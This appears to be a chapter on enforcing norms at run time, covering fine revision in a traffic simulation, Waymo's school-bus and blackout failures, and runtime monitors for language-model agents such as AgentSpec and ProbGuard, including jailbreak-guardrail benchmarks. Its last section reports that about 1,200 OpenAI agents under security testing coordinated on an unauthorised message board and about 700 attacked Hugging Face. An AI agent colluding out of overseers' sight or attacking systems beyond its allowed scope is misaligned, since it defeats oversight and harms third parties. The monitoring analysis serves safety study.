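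Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a supervisor that adjusts fines while the system runs. They tested it in a traffic simulator, on a two-lane ring road with 40 or 80 cars and sometimes an obstacle in the outer lane. The city's two goals are that a lap takes less than 2.5 times the theoretical average and that few cars are at a standstill (under 5% in light traffic and 25% in heavy traffic). The city enforces a speed limit of 3 or 8 metres per second and a minimum distance of 1 or 2 metres to the car ahead. The fine for breaking each norm ranges from 0 to 3 units.

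Three of the four types of driver in the simulation are "brave", meaning that they drive fast and close to the car ahead if they can afford it. They differ in what they are willing to pay. The fourth type is cautious and pays nothing. If all four types are equally common, the fine for speeding has this effect:

| Fine | Drivers with a reason to speed | Share of all drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 100% |
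| 1 | Brave drivers with a medium or large budget | 50% |
| 2 | Brave drivers with a large budget | 25% |
| 3 | Nobody | 0% |

These shares are upper limits, because a driver with a reason to speed may be stuck behind a slower car or may choose not to speed. The supervisor has to learn from observation how many drivers break each norm and how this affects the city's goals. It records both in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one condition depends on others. The network keeps separate figures for each traffic situation, since a norm that helps on a crowded road may be useless on an empty one.

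To see how a revision works, suppose the fine for speeding is 1 and half the drivers speed. The network has learned that the city meets its goals 80% of the time when drivers obey the limit and 40% of the time when they break it. Overall, it meets them 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% of the time, but it wants 75%. One of the supervisor's strategies calculates the necessary change in the violation rate:

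Δ = (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.40 − 0.80) = −0.375

Violations must therefore fall from 50% to 12.5%. A fine of 2 would only guarantee a rate of 25% or less, so the supervisor raises the fine to 3. It then observes the traffic again and makes another revision if the city still misses its target.

With two norms, this calculation can go wrong. Suppose everybody currently breaks both norms, and slow driving and long gaps each help traffic but together leave too little room on the road:

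| Speed limit | Minimum distance | City meets its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Broken | 40% |
| Obeyed | Broken | 80% |
| Broken | Obeyed | 80% |
| Obeyed | Obeyed | 50% |

When calculated for each norm separately, violations should fall from 100% to 12.5%, which would raise success to 75%. If both changes happen at once, success reaches only 56%. A more elaborate strategy that accounts for the interaction between the norms can show that changing one of them is enough.

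The network can also treat an effect as a cause. In a jam, nobody can drive faster than 8 metres per second, so the data show every driver obeying the limit while the city misses its goals. The supervisor may then infer that the limit is harmful and reduce the fine. The error would show up only after the lower fine was tried on real traffic.

### How quickly the supervisor met its target

Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 12 experiments, combining three mixtures of drivers with four pairs of norms. To save time, they used only two traffic situations: light traffic with an obstacle and heavy traffic without one. Each situation allows 16 combinations of fines, so there are 256 configurations. They started the supervisor from every configuration and counted the revisions it made before finding a configuration that met the target.

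The strategy that includes interactions took about 6 revisions on average, with experiment averages ranging from 2 to 12. Simpler strategies did just as well or slightly better when many configurations met the target. In the hardest experiment, where only 3 of the 256 configurations met it, the strategy with interactions averaged about 12 revisions, while the other five strategies averaged between 20 and 52.

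Dell'Anna and colleagues set a different target for each experiment to vary the difficulty. The supervisor was certain to reach the target eventually, because it kept trying new configurations and at least three met the target in every experiment. The results therefore measure the speed of the search, not how often adjusting fines would be enough in a real city. The researchers say that the norms sometimes need to change too.

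The paper also overstates the advantage over guessing. It says that a random search in the hardest experiment would explore 98.8% of the configurations on average, but 98.8% is the share of configurations that miss the target. A supervisor that picks untried configurations at random would need (256 − 3) / (3 + 1) ≈ 63 revisions on average to find one of the three good ones. The best strategy is about five times as fast as guessing, while the slowest, at 52 revisions, is only a little faster. In the easiest experiment, 96 configurations met the target and guessing would take fewer than two revisions on average, so no strategy could do much better.

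Even 12 revisions could be slow outside a simulator. If a city needs two weeks of data to judge each new set of fines, 12 revisions will take nearly six months, and drivers will face unsuitable fines for most of that time. Drivers' preferences may also change during those months, but the experiments assume that they stay the same and that the supervisor has estimated them correctly.

### Monitors that miss violations

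The experiments also assume that the supervisor sees every violation, which real monitors rarely do. Who does the monitoring matters too. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Monitoring norms*, compare research from several fields. An authority usually monitors legal norms, the members of a community monitor social norms, and individuals monitor their own moral norms. In software, a separate program can monitor the agents, or the agents can monitor each other.

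Mutual monitoring suits a system without a central authority, but an agent's own goals may conflict with its task of monitoring others. For example, a delivery company's cars could report every rival car that drives too close but not report each other. Dastani and colleagues cite a field study of littering which found that people in three cultural settings sometimes enforce norms even when doing so disadvantages them. A car's software will do this only if its owner accepts the disadvantage.

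Monitors have to process large streams of data as they arrive. Dastani and colleagues point out that even when a monitor can observe every relevant action, the check may require too much computation to be practical.

A monitor is partial if it cannot distinguish between some of the system's traces. Suppose two cameras record when a car enters and leaves a one-kilometre stretch of road with a limit of 50 km/h. A car that takes 72 seconds may have driven at 50 km/h throughout, or it may have driven the first half at 100 km/h, past a school, and the second half at 33 km/h. The cameras record the same two times in both cases.

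The city can install more cameras or weaken the norm until the existing ones can detect every violation. Dastani and colleagues describe the second option for cases where more information is unavailable or expensive. The norm "never exceed 50 km/h" would become "do not exceed an average of 50 km/h". The cameras can enforce the new norm perfectly, but it allows the car to pass the school at 100 km/h. If the limit exists to protect children, the city should pay for a camera at the school instead of weakening the norm.

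Missed violations also weaken the fines. Suppose a driver would pay up to €15 to speed, and the fine is €100. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, speeding costs the driver €10 on average, so the fine would have to exceed €150 to deter them. If the monitor also wrongly fines 1% of law-abiding drivers, obeying the limit lowers the chance of a fine by only 9 percentage points, and the necessary fine rises to about €167. Where only 5% of drivers speed, nearly two out of three fines would then go to innocent people, because law-abiding drivers far outnumber speeders.

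A supervisor that learns from such a monitor can draw the wrong conclusion. In the earlier example, half the drivers speed, and the city meets its goals 80% of the time under obedience and 40% under violation. If the monitor misses half the violations, it records those drivers as obedient, and the success rate under obedience appears to be (0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%) / 0.75 ≈ 67%. The supervisor will then calculate that even full obedience cannot reach the 75% target, when it would in fact achieve 80%, and might abandon a norm that works.

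### Keeping some norms out of the supervisor's reach

Even a supervisor with perfect information may abandon a norm that people care about. The city's two goals in the simulation concern travel time and standing cars, not collisions. If traffic flows better when cars drive half a metre apart, the supervisor can better meet these goals by lowering the fine for driving too close, possibly to zero. A fine of zero would in effect abolish a norm that protects people's lives.

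Dell'Anna and colleagues let the supervisor lower fines because norms can be ineffective or even harmful when everybody obeys them. This is a good reason when a norm exists only to keep traffic moving, such as a rule about which lane to use. But a minimum distance has a purpose of its own, which the supervisor can take into account only if somebody has included it among the goals.

The risk grows if a program can change more than the fines. *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz) describes an earlier version of the supervisor that revises the norms themselves. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) also describes revising norms based on observed behaviour, without control over the design of the agents. A speed limit could then rise from 3 to 8 metres per second because the data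 support it, and after several such changes people may no longer remember why the original limit was 3.

Adding "no collisions" to the city's goals helps, but the supervisor aims for a set probability of success, and a target of 75% accepts failure a quarter of the time. Serious collisions are also rare. If one occurs in every 10,000 observation periods, the supervisor may try dozens of configurations without seeing a collision, and so learn nothing about which fines prevent them.

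It is safer to exclude some norms from revision. Eberhardinger, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013), in *Model-driven synthesis of monitoring infrastructure for reliable adaptive multi-agent systems*, provide a possible structure, although they designed it for reliability, with power plants as their main example. They distinguish two kinds of constraint:

- Hard constraints must hold whenever the system is in normal operation. If one fails, the agents stop all critical actions while the system reconfigures itself.
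- Soft constraints describe desirable behaviour. The system may break them, and it can respond in the background while it continues to work.

A hard constraint can also limit how many soft ones the system breaks at once. In one of their examples, two values should each stay below 200, and the system may exceed either limit but never both. A city could let the supervisor suspend the speed limit or the minimum distance, but not both. Because a breach of any one hard constraint requires a response, each agent can have its own observer, and no observer needs a view of the whole system.

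This separation resembles the one between hard and soft ethics, and it leaves people to decide which norms belong on which side. It also reduces the supervisor's options. If the city fixes the fine for driving too close at 3 in both traffic situations, only 16 of the 256 configurations remain, and none may meet the target. If none does, the supervisor should stop searching and report this to the city. Officials could accept slower traffic, build another lane or, after a public decision, change the fixed norm. They need that last option because a fixed norm can be wrong, for example if it fines drivers who move closer together to let an ambulance through.

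But revising a norm does not make drivers obey it. Eberhardinger and colleagues assume a controller that can intervene in the agents, which a city cannot do with private cars. If the fine is 2, drivers with a large budget will keep driving too close and pay it, so the norm will bind only those who cannot afford to break it. A fine of 3 deters everybody in the simulation because no driver there has a larger budget. Drivers' budgets in real cities have no such limit, so a norm that protects lives needs a penalty that drivers cannot simply pay, such as the loss of their licence.

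## A robotaxi fleet that passed stopped school buses and stalled in a power cut

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a fleet of robotaxis in several US cities. In the 2025–26 school year its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and in December 2025 many of them stalled in the streets of San Francisco during a power cut. A fine or the loss of a licence can change how a human driver behaves the next day, but a ticket for a driverless car changes nothing until engineers rewrite the software, which then goes to every car in the fleet.

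### A simple rule and a camera on every bus

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped and is showing its red lights or stop arm. They may not drive on until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The law makes a limited exception for physically divided highways. The core of the rule has the same form as the care home's privacy norm:

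- □(signals → ¬pass)

The rule against passing a stopped school bus is a safety property, so a breach cannot be undone once the car has gone past. The rule is also easy to check from outside the car. The Austin school district put cameras on all its buses in 2016, and footage of suspected violations goes automatically to a contractor, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains. The district then mails tickets to the cars' owners.

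The cameras had been running since the first week of school in August 2025, but the district looked for a pattern in Waymo's behaviour only after it heard of a similar case in Atlanta. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant chief of the district's police said the district's bus drivers had reported nothing.

In the Atlanta case, on 22 September, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front, close to students getting off, and past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of it from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA considered earlier cases likely, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

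Waymo was also monitoring its cars. Its later recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known event of the recalled kind to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went on. Waymo's field monitoring identified that event, and in October its engineers were already analysing a rise in such passes. Waymo did not state in the report how many of them it had found by itself. NHTSA asked about this on 3 December in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and also asked how the company checks that its cars obey the signals on buses. Europe's AI Act will require providers of the systems it covers to do such monitoring, but in Austin much of the evidence came from a school district with no access to the software.

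### Why a car that had stopped drove on

A car can break the rule because it does not recognise the bus or its signals, because its software contains the wrong rule, or because it ranks another aim above the right one. Waymo attributes the recalled behaviour to the ranking:

1. The car slows or stops for the bus.
2. The software also has features that keep the car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses.
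3. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. Getting out of the way took precedence over staying stopped, so the car drove on.

Both rules make sense, and the second had caused no such trouble before the predictions changed. Tools like those that check the care robot's rules for conflicts might have found this conflict, but only if the engineers had considered that a car waiting for a bus could also count as being in the bus's way.

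The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 that began with a perception problem. In clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on an undivided road. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

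After the agent answered "No", the car no longer applied the rule. A monitor that accepted the answer as fact would have found no breach in the car's own trace, but the camera on the bus recorded one. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain the agent's mistake. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that the company uses remote operators when a car cannot determine how to handle a situation.

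The evidence that the cars followed a wrong rule is weaker. A district official quoted by School Transportation News said that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, where a driver may continue after stopping, and that some did not stop at all. The district could prove the breaches from its footage, but only Waymo had the data to determine whether a car was following the wrong rule or overriding the right one, because the two look the same on video.

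The January mistake suggests a different default for when a car is unsure about a bus's signals. Waiting would delay the car by perhaps a minute, while driving on may endanger a child, so the car could wait until the bus leaves or require two agents to agree before it passes. Buses could also transmit their status, which would make cars less dependent on cameras. Systems that alert drivers to stopped school buses already exist.

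### What happened after the update

On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a correction ahead of its normal release schedule. The new software no longer ranks keeping out of the way above staying stopped for a bus. It reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that the cameras had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the count had risen to 23, as Education Week (2026) reported. These counts give the following rates:

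| Period | Violations | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Start of school year to 5 November | 14 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 20 November | 5 | 2.3 |
| 20 November to 23 January | 4 | 0.4 |

Some of the cars involved in the five November violations may still have been running the old software, so those violations do not show that the correction failed. Old software is less likely to explain the later four. About six of those nine weeks were school weeks, so the earlier average of 1.5 violations a week would have produced about nine. At that rate, four or fewer would occur by chance in about one in 18 such periods. The update therefore probably helped, but the cars still did not comply reliably.

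The ranking error also does not seem to explain all the earlier violations. Waymo links 12 citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November, while the district had 19 violations on video by 20 November. Some of the others may not have led to a citation or may have had a different cause.

Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The cars already had the new software, so the recall put the correction on record without changing them again. That month the company brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses. More violations followed, including those of 12 and 14 January. Talk 1370, a local radio station, reported another on 25 March.

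### The slow loop around the fleet

Waymo's cars react to traffic within a fraction of a second, but correcting the software involves a much slower loop of observation, diagnosis, update and renewed observation:

| Step | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Field monitoring finds the first known event of the recalled kind | 22 September 2025 |
| Diagnosis | Engineers find the ranking error | October 2025 |
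| Decision | A safety committee approves the update | 30 October 2025 |
| Correction | The update reaches all affected cars | 5–17 November 2025 |
| Renewed observation | Bus cameras record further violations | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| New diagnosis | The NTSB publishes the remote agent's wrong answer | 3 March 2026 |
| Review of the correction | NHTSA asks whether the recall was adequate | 6 November 2026 |

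The update was complete eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Almost a year after that, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review that covers 2,895 vehicles. The query is not a finding, and it was still open in December 2026.

NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the period after the update was also much longer than the period before it. In an invented example with 10 incidents in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 12 in the 36 school weeks after it, most incidents would come after the update even though the weekly rate fell by 73%. The real figures are not public, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing. Judging the correction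 also requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, a figure NHTSA requested from Waymo in December 2025.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times. Austin had roughly 20 school weeks between then and the query, and the old rate would have produced about 30 violations in that time. If the district's cameras and ticketing worked as before, the lack of citations is good evidence that the later changes helped there. It is weaker evidence for cities where buses carry no cameras.

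### Whether to keep driving during the repair

In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 and from 15:00 to 19:00 until it could guarantee they would obey the law. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo refused. He said "the Waymos were not learning", unlike human drivers, who tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

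Waymo defends itself by pointing to its overall safety record. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), its chief safety officer cites the company's own figure of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than with human drivers. Waymo also states that the behaviour that led to the recall caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. If its crash figure is right, taking the cars off the road for eight hours a day could do harm, because some passengers would switch to more dangerous human-driven cars.

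Most of the drivers who pass school buses illegally are human. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 violations by all drivers in the Austin district, apparently per year. Waymo's 23 in five months would come to about 46 in a ten-month school year, or 0.7% of that total. Its cars did worse than the average driver only if they made up less than 0.7% of the traffic that met a stopped bus. The crash record does not show whether they did worse, because it measures crashes rather than illegal passes.

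The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Even if all 23 passes in Austin ended without a collision, the risk of one could be as high as 12% per pass at 95% confidence. The rule against passing a stopped school bus exists because a child may step out from where no driver or sensor can see them.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of self-driving cars, asks what to do during the investigation, and he expects the final NTSB report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo has since shown that it can limit its service while it works on a problem. When its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways in 2026, it restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA's summary of that recall.

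A similar restriction would have been justified in Austin once violations continued after the update, though it could have been narrower than the district demanded. The district knows where and when its buses stop, so Waymo could have kept its cars off those streets at those times. This would have prevented far fewer rides than an eight-hour ban, but it would have been less reliable because buses can run late.

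### Too many questions at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, as eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reports. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. At some of these junctions, though, the car first sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it may go.

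Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the stalls to a backlog of confirmation requests. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests in a short time that cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it on Sunday evening, according to Fortune (2025).

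Waymo did not publish the number of operators or the waiting times, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 600 cars are on the road, and each reaches a dark signal every six minutes of driving. Ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute.

| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for an answer |
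|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Few | About 30 seconds |
| 30% | 30 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 50% | 50 | 360 | 18 minutes |

At 30%, ten more requests arrive each minute than the operators can answer, so the queue grows. It stops growing at 200 cars, a third of the fleet, only because a car waiting at a junction cannot reach another dark signal and send a new request. The 400 cars still moving then send 20 requests a minute, the most the operators can answer. In real traffic the queue would be worse, because the waiting cars would also block others.

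As in the simulated traffic jam, the trouble comes from many cars doing something reasonable at the same time, not from a fault in any one car. On an ordinary day, the cars' requests are largely independent and spread out, but during a power cut hundreds of cars have the same reason to make one.

Some robotaxis in San Francisco also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

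Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example, either cutting the share of requests from 30% to 15% or adding ten operators would prevent the lasting queue. Operators could also answer once for several cars. If 200 junctions were dark, they could confirm that in ten minutes and share the answers with the whole fleet. Each car would still have to check for itself that the junction was clear.

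A monitor for the fleet could also track the queue. Suppose the norm is that no car may wait more than two minutes for an answer. In the 30% example, the wait reaches that limit after about four and a half minutes, when 40 cars are in the queue. The system could then direct the other cars to pull over somewhere safe before they reached a dark junction. Waymo ordered its cars to pull over and later brought them back to their depots in waves, but by then the city was already urging residents to stay off the streets.

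A car waiting at a school bus can safely stay where it is, so making it more decisive would be the wrong remedy. But a car that waits at a junction where the traffic lights are out may block an ambulance. Waymo therefore needs a different default for each situation in which an operator is slow to answer or may be wrong.

The update for power cuts will also be harder to check than the one for school buses. The robotaxis in Austin meet stopped buses every school day, so the school district's cameras can show within weeks whether a correction has worked. Power cuts as large as San Francisco's are rare, and the update may not be fully tested until another one happens.

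## Language-model agents held to rules while they act

A language-model agent is a program in which a model receives an instruction and a list of tools for actions such as running code, transferring money or moving a robot arm. The model chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. The same request can lead to different actions in different runs. Engineers usually cannot repair such an agent by changing how it ranks two rules, as Waymo could with its cars, because the model contains no written ranking. Developers therefore put the rules in a separate layer that checks each action before the agent carries it out, as in the care robot.

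### A trigger, a check and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule has three parts:

- The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as a planned action, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task.
- The check is a list of conditions, and the rule applies only if all of them are true.
- The response can stop the agent, ask the user for permission, carry out a substitute action, or notify the model of the breach so that it plans something else.

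One of their rules asks the user for confirmation before the agent sends money to anyone outside the family. Another protects household objects from water. In simplified form, it reads:

- Trigger: pour
- Check: the target is not on the list of things that may get wet
- Response: stop

Suppose somebody tells a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The model plans five actions:

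| Planned action | Does it trigger the rule? | Is the condition true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find mug | No | – | Robot continues |
| Fill mug with water | No | – | Robot continues |
| Pick up mug | No | – | Robot continues |
| Find laptop | No | – | Robot continues |
| Pour | Yes | Yes, the laptop is not on the list | Robot stops |

If the fourth action had been "find houseplant", the robot would have watered the plant. The action "pour" does not name its target, so the check has to identify it from the earlier action "find laptop". AgentSpec gives its checks access to earlier actions, but its rule language has no operators such as "once" or "since", so a developer has to program any condition that depends on the past.

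This rule alone covers 96 of the hazardous cases in the household tests, but it is narrow. If the robot drops the full mug onto the laptop, the rule does not apply because the action is "drop". The robot also cannot empty the mug into the bathtub unless someone has put the bathtub on the list.

### Results for code, homes and cars

Wang and colleagues tested the code agent with 750 risky instructions covering 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's summary gives the figure as over 90%, which fits only if two kinds of risk are left out. The rules flagged nothing for those two because the agent's programs did not contain the flaw in question. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs themselves and allowed 58 to run because they were harmless.

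Without rules, the simulated household robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the kind of hazard. With rules, it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of hazard, so the test does not show how the robot would handle a danger nobody had described.

In the driving tests, the rules prevented the violation in all eight scenarios. The driving software, Apollo, combines neural networks with hand-written code and does not use a language model. The result shows that the rule format also works for cars, but not that it can control a language model driving one.

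Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average run took about 10 seconds for the household robot and 25 for the code agent. The delay is much longer if the response is to ask a person or the model.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. The household result is less clear. The paper gives 95.56% as both the precision and the share of hazardous cases caught, but it also gives a recall of 70.96%, which would mean the rules missed nearly three in ten hazardous cases.

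A person reading the rules can easily spot some of the model's mistakes. One rule banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. Another was meant to keep the car below 30 km/h in fog or rain but applied only in the fast lane. A model can therefore save work by drafting rules, as long as someone who knows the setting reviews them.

### Predicting a breach from past runs

A rule that takes effect just before a breach can come too late if the danger builds up gradually. Suppose a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If it leaves to fetch a parcel and does not return in time, it breaks the rule without taking any forbidden action.

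Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor for such cases, which they first released as Pro2Guard. Unlike the consequence engine, it needs no simulator at run time, because it learns from past runs:

1. An expert names the conditions that matter, such as "stove on" and "robot in kitchen". Each possible combination of conditions is a state.
2. The program counts how often each state followed each other state in past runs.
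3. It converts the counts into probabilities. It first adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that it does not treat an event as impossible merely because it has not happened yet.
4. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this falls below a threshold, it intervenes.

A small invented example has three states. The stove is on, the monitor checks every ten minutes, and "away too long" is the breach:

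| Current state | In the kitchen at next check | Away at next check | Away too long at next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | 80 times → 90% | 8 times → 10% | Impossible |
| Away | 5 times → 60% | Impossible | 3 times → 40% |

The 90% is (80 + 1) / (88 + 2), and the 40% is (3 + 1) / (8 + 2). Let *k*ₙ be the probability of a breach within *n* checks if the robot is in the kitchen now, and *a*ₙ the probability if it is away:

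- *k*ₙ = 0.9*k*ₙ₋₁ + 0.1*a*ₙ₋₁
- *a*ₙ = 0.6*k*ₙ₋₁ + 0.4

Both start at zero for *n* = 0, which gives:

| Checks ahead | Breach if in the kitchen now | Breach if away now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 42.4% |

If the designer accepts a 30% risk of a breach over the next half hour, the monitor intervenes when it detects that the robot is away from the stove, while there is still time to turn back. Lowering the limit to 5% makes the monitor intervene while the robot is still at the stove, even though more than 92% of such half hours would pass without a breach.

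The 40% in this example comes from only eight cases, three of which were breaches. The 95% confidence interval for the true probability is about 9% to 76%. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each of their models from 30 runs. They calculated that guaranteeing an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the model.

The method also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. A robot on its third errand may be more likely to forget the stove than one on its first, but the method treats both as "away". *SafetyDrift* (2026) applied a statistical test to agents' runs, which rejected this assumption. Using the last three states instead of one improved predictions of the next state by only 8.3 percentage points, so the assumption may be acceptable in practice.

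### The cost of intervening early

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard with two responses on a household agent. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to the model's instructions. The threshold is the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe, so a higher one is stricter. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many completed tasks each response cost for every unsafe run it prevented:

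| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

The last gain in safety brings the largest loss of completed tasks. Raising the threshold for stopping from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents a further 2.6 unsafe runs in every hundred, but about ten fewer tasks are completed. Warning the agent instead of stopping it loses far fewer tasks because the agent can find another way to finish, but 14% of runs remain unsafe, partly because the model can ignore the warning.

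Stopping can also be the wrong response. If the robot halts on the porch while the stove is on, it can no longer go back and turn the stove off. A substitute action, such as switching the stove off remotely, would prevent the breach and let the robot finish its errand.

The driving tests show the same conflict. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned of every violation and raised no false alarms in the safe scenarios. But in three of the seven violation scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation, and in one of them only 0.01 seconds before. At 0.7, six of the seven warnings came at least 13 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

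### Tests by other researchers

*AgentSpec* and *ProbGuard* report results from their developers' own tests. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that this is typical, since each enforcement system comes with its own benchmark. The checks measured in that paper had no significant effect.

A different group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested AgentSpec in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, using simulated household tasks with instructions designed to cause harm. The harm occurred in 48% of cases without protection and in 36% with AgentSpec, compared with 0% in the original tests of AgentSpec. In 80% of the hostile runs, AgentSpec never intervened. It wrongly blocked only 3.4% of safe instructions. RoboSafe, the most protective system in the comparison, reduced harm to 6% but blocked 91% of safe instructions.

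The gap between 0% and 36% probably arose because many of the hazards had no matching rule. *HomeGuard* (2026), which presents a rival system, argues that writing conditions by hand is impractical in real homes, where many objects can interact. ProbGuard also depends on handwritten conditions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) rebuilt ProbGuard for general agent tasks, where no expert had defined the conditions, and found that it generalised less well than the paper's own method.

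He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, compared AgentSpec with their own system on simulated customer service. Soteria has the agent write a plan first and uses an automated prover to check it against the rules. If a monitor later blocks an action, the agent can return to the plan to find a permitted way forward. The results below are for Claude Opus 4.6:

| System | Airline tasks without a violation | Airline tasks completed without a violation | Retail tasks without a violation | Retail tasks completed without a violation |
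|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 82% | 52% | 88% | 47% |
| AgentSpec | 86% | 56% | 89% | 38% |
| Soteria | 100% | 88% | 100% | 90% |

Soteria's monitor blocks every action that would break one of the formal rules, so its 100% score is less impressive than it looks. He et al. also corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. The higher completion rates are more informative, because blocking alone cannot produce them. An airline task cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.34 with AgentSpec.

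A plan also helps enforce liveness properties, such as the rule that the agent must read a file back after writing to it. A monitor that only blocks actions cannot make the agent do this, but the prover can reject a plan that leaves the step out.

Enforcement may interfere mainly with harmless work. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), an enforcer refused 4.6 actions per harmless run, compared with 2.4 per run with planted malicious instructions.

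### The July 2026 incident

All these tests involve one agent at a time. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was testing their computer security skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

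According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press coverage, detection took this long:

| Event | Date | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | 11–13 July | 0–2 |
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI makes a public statement | 21 July | 10 |

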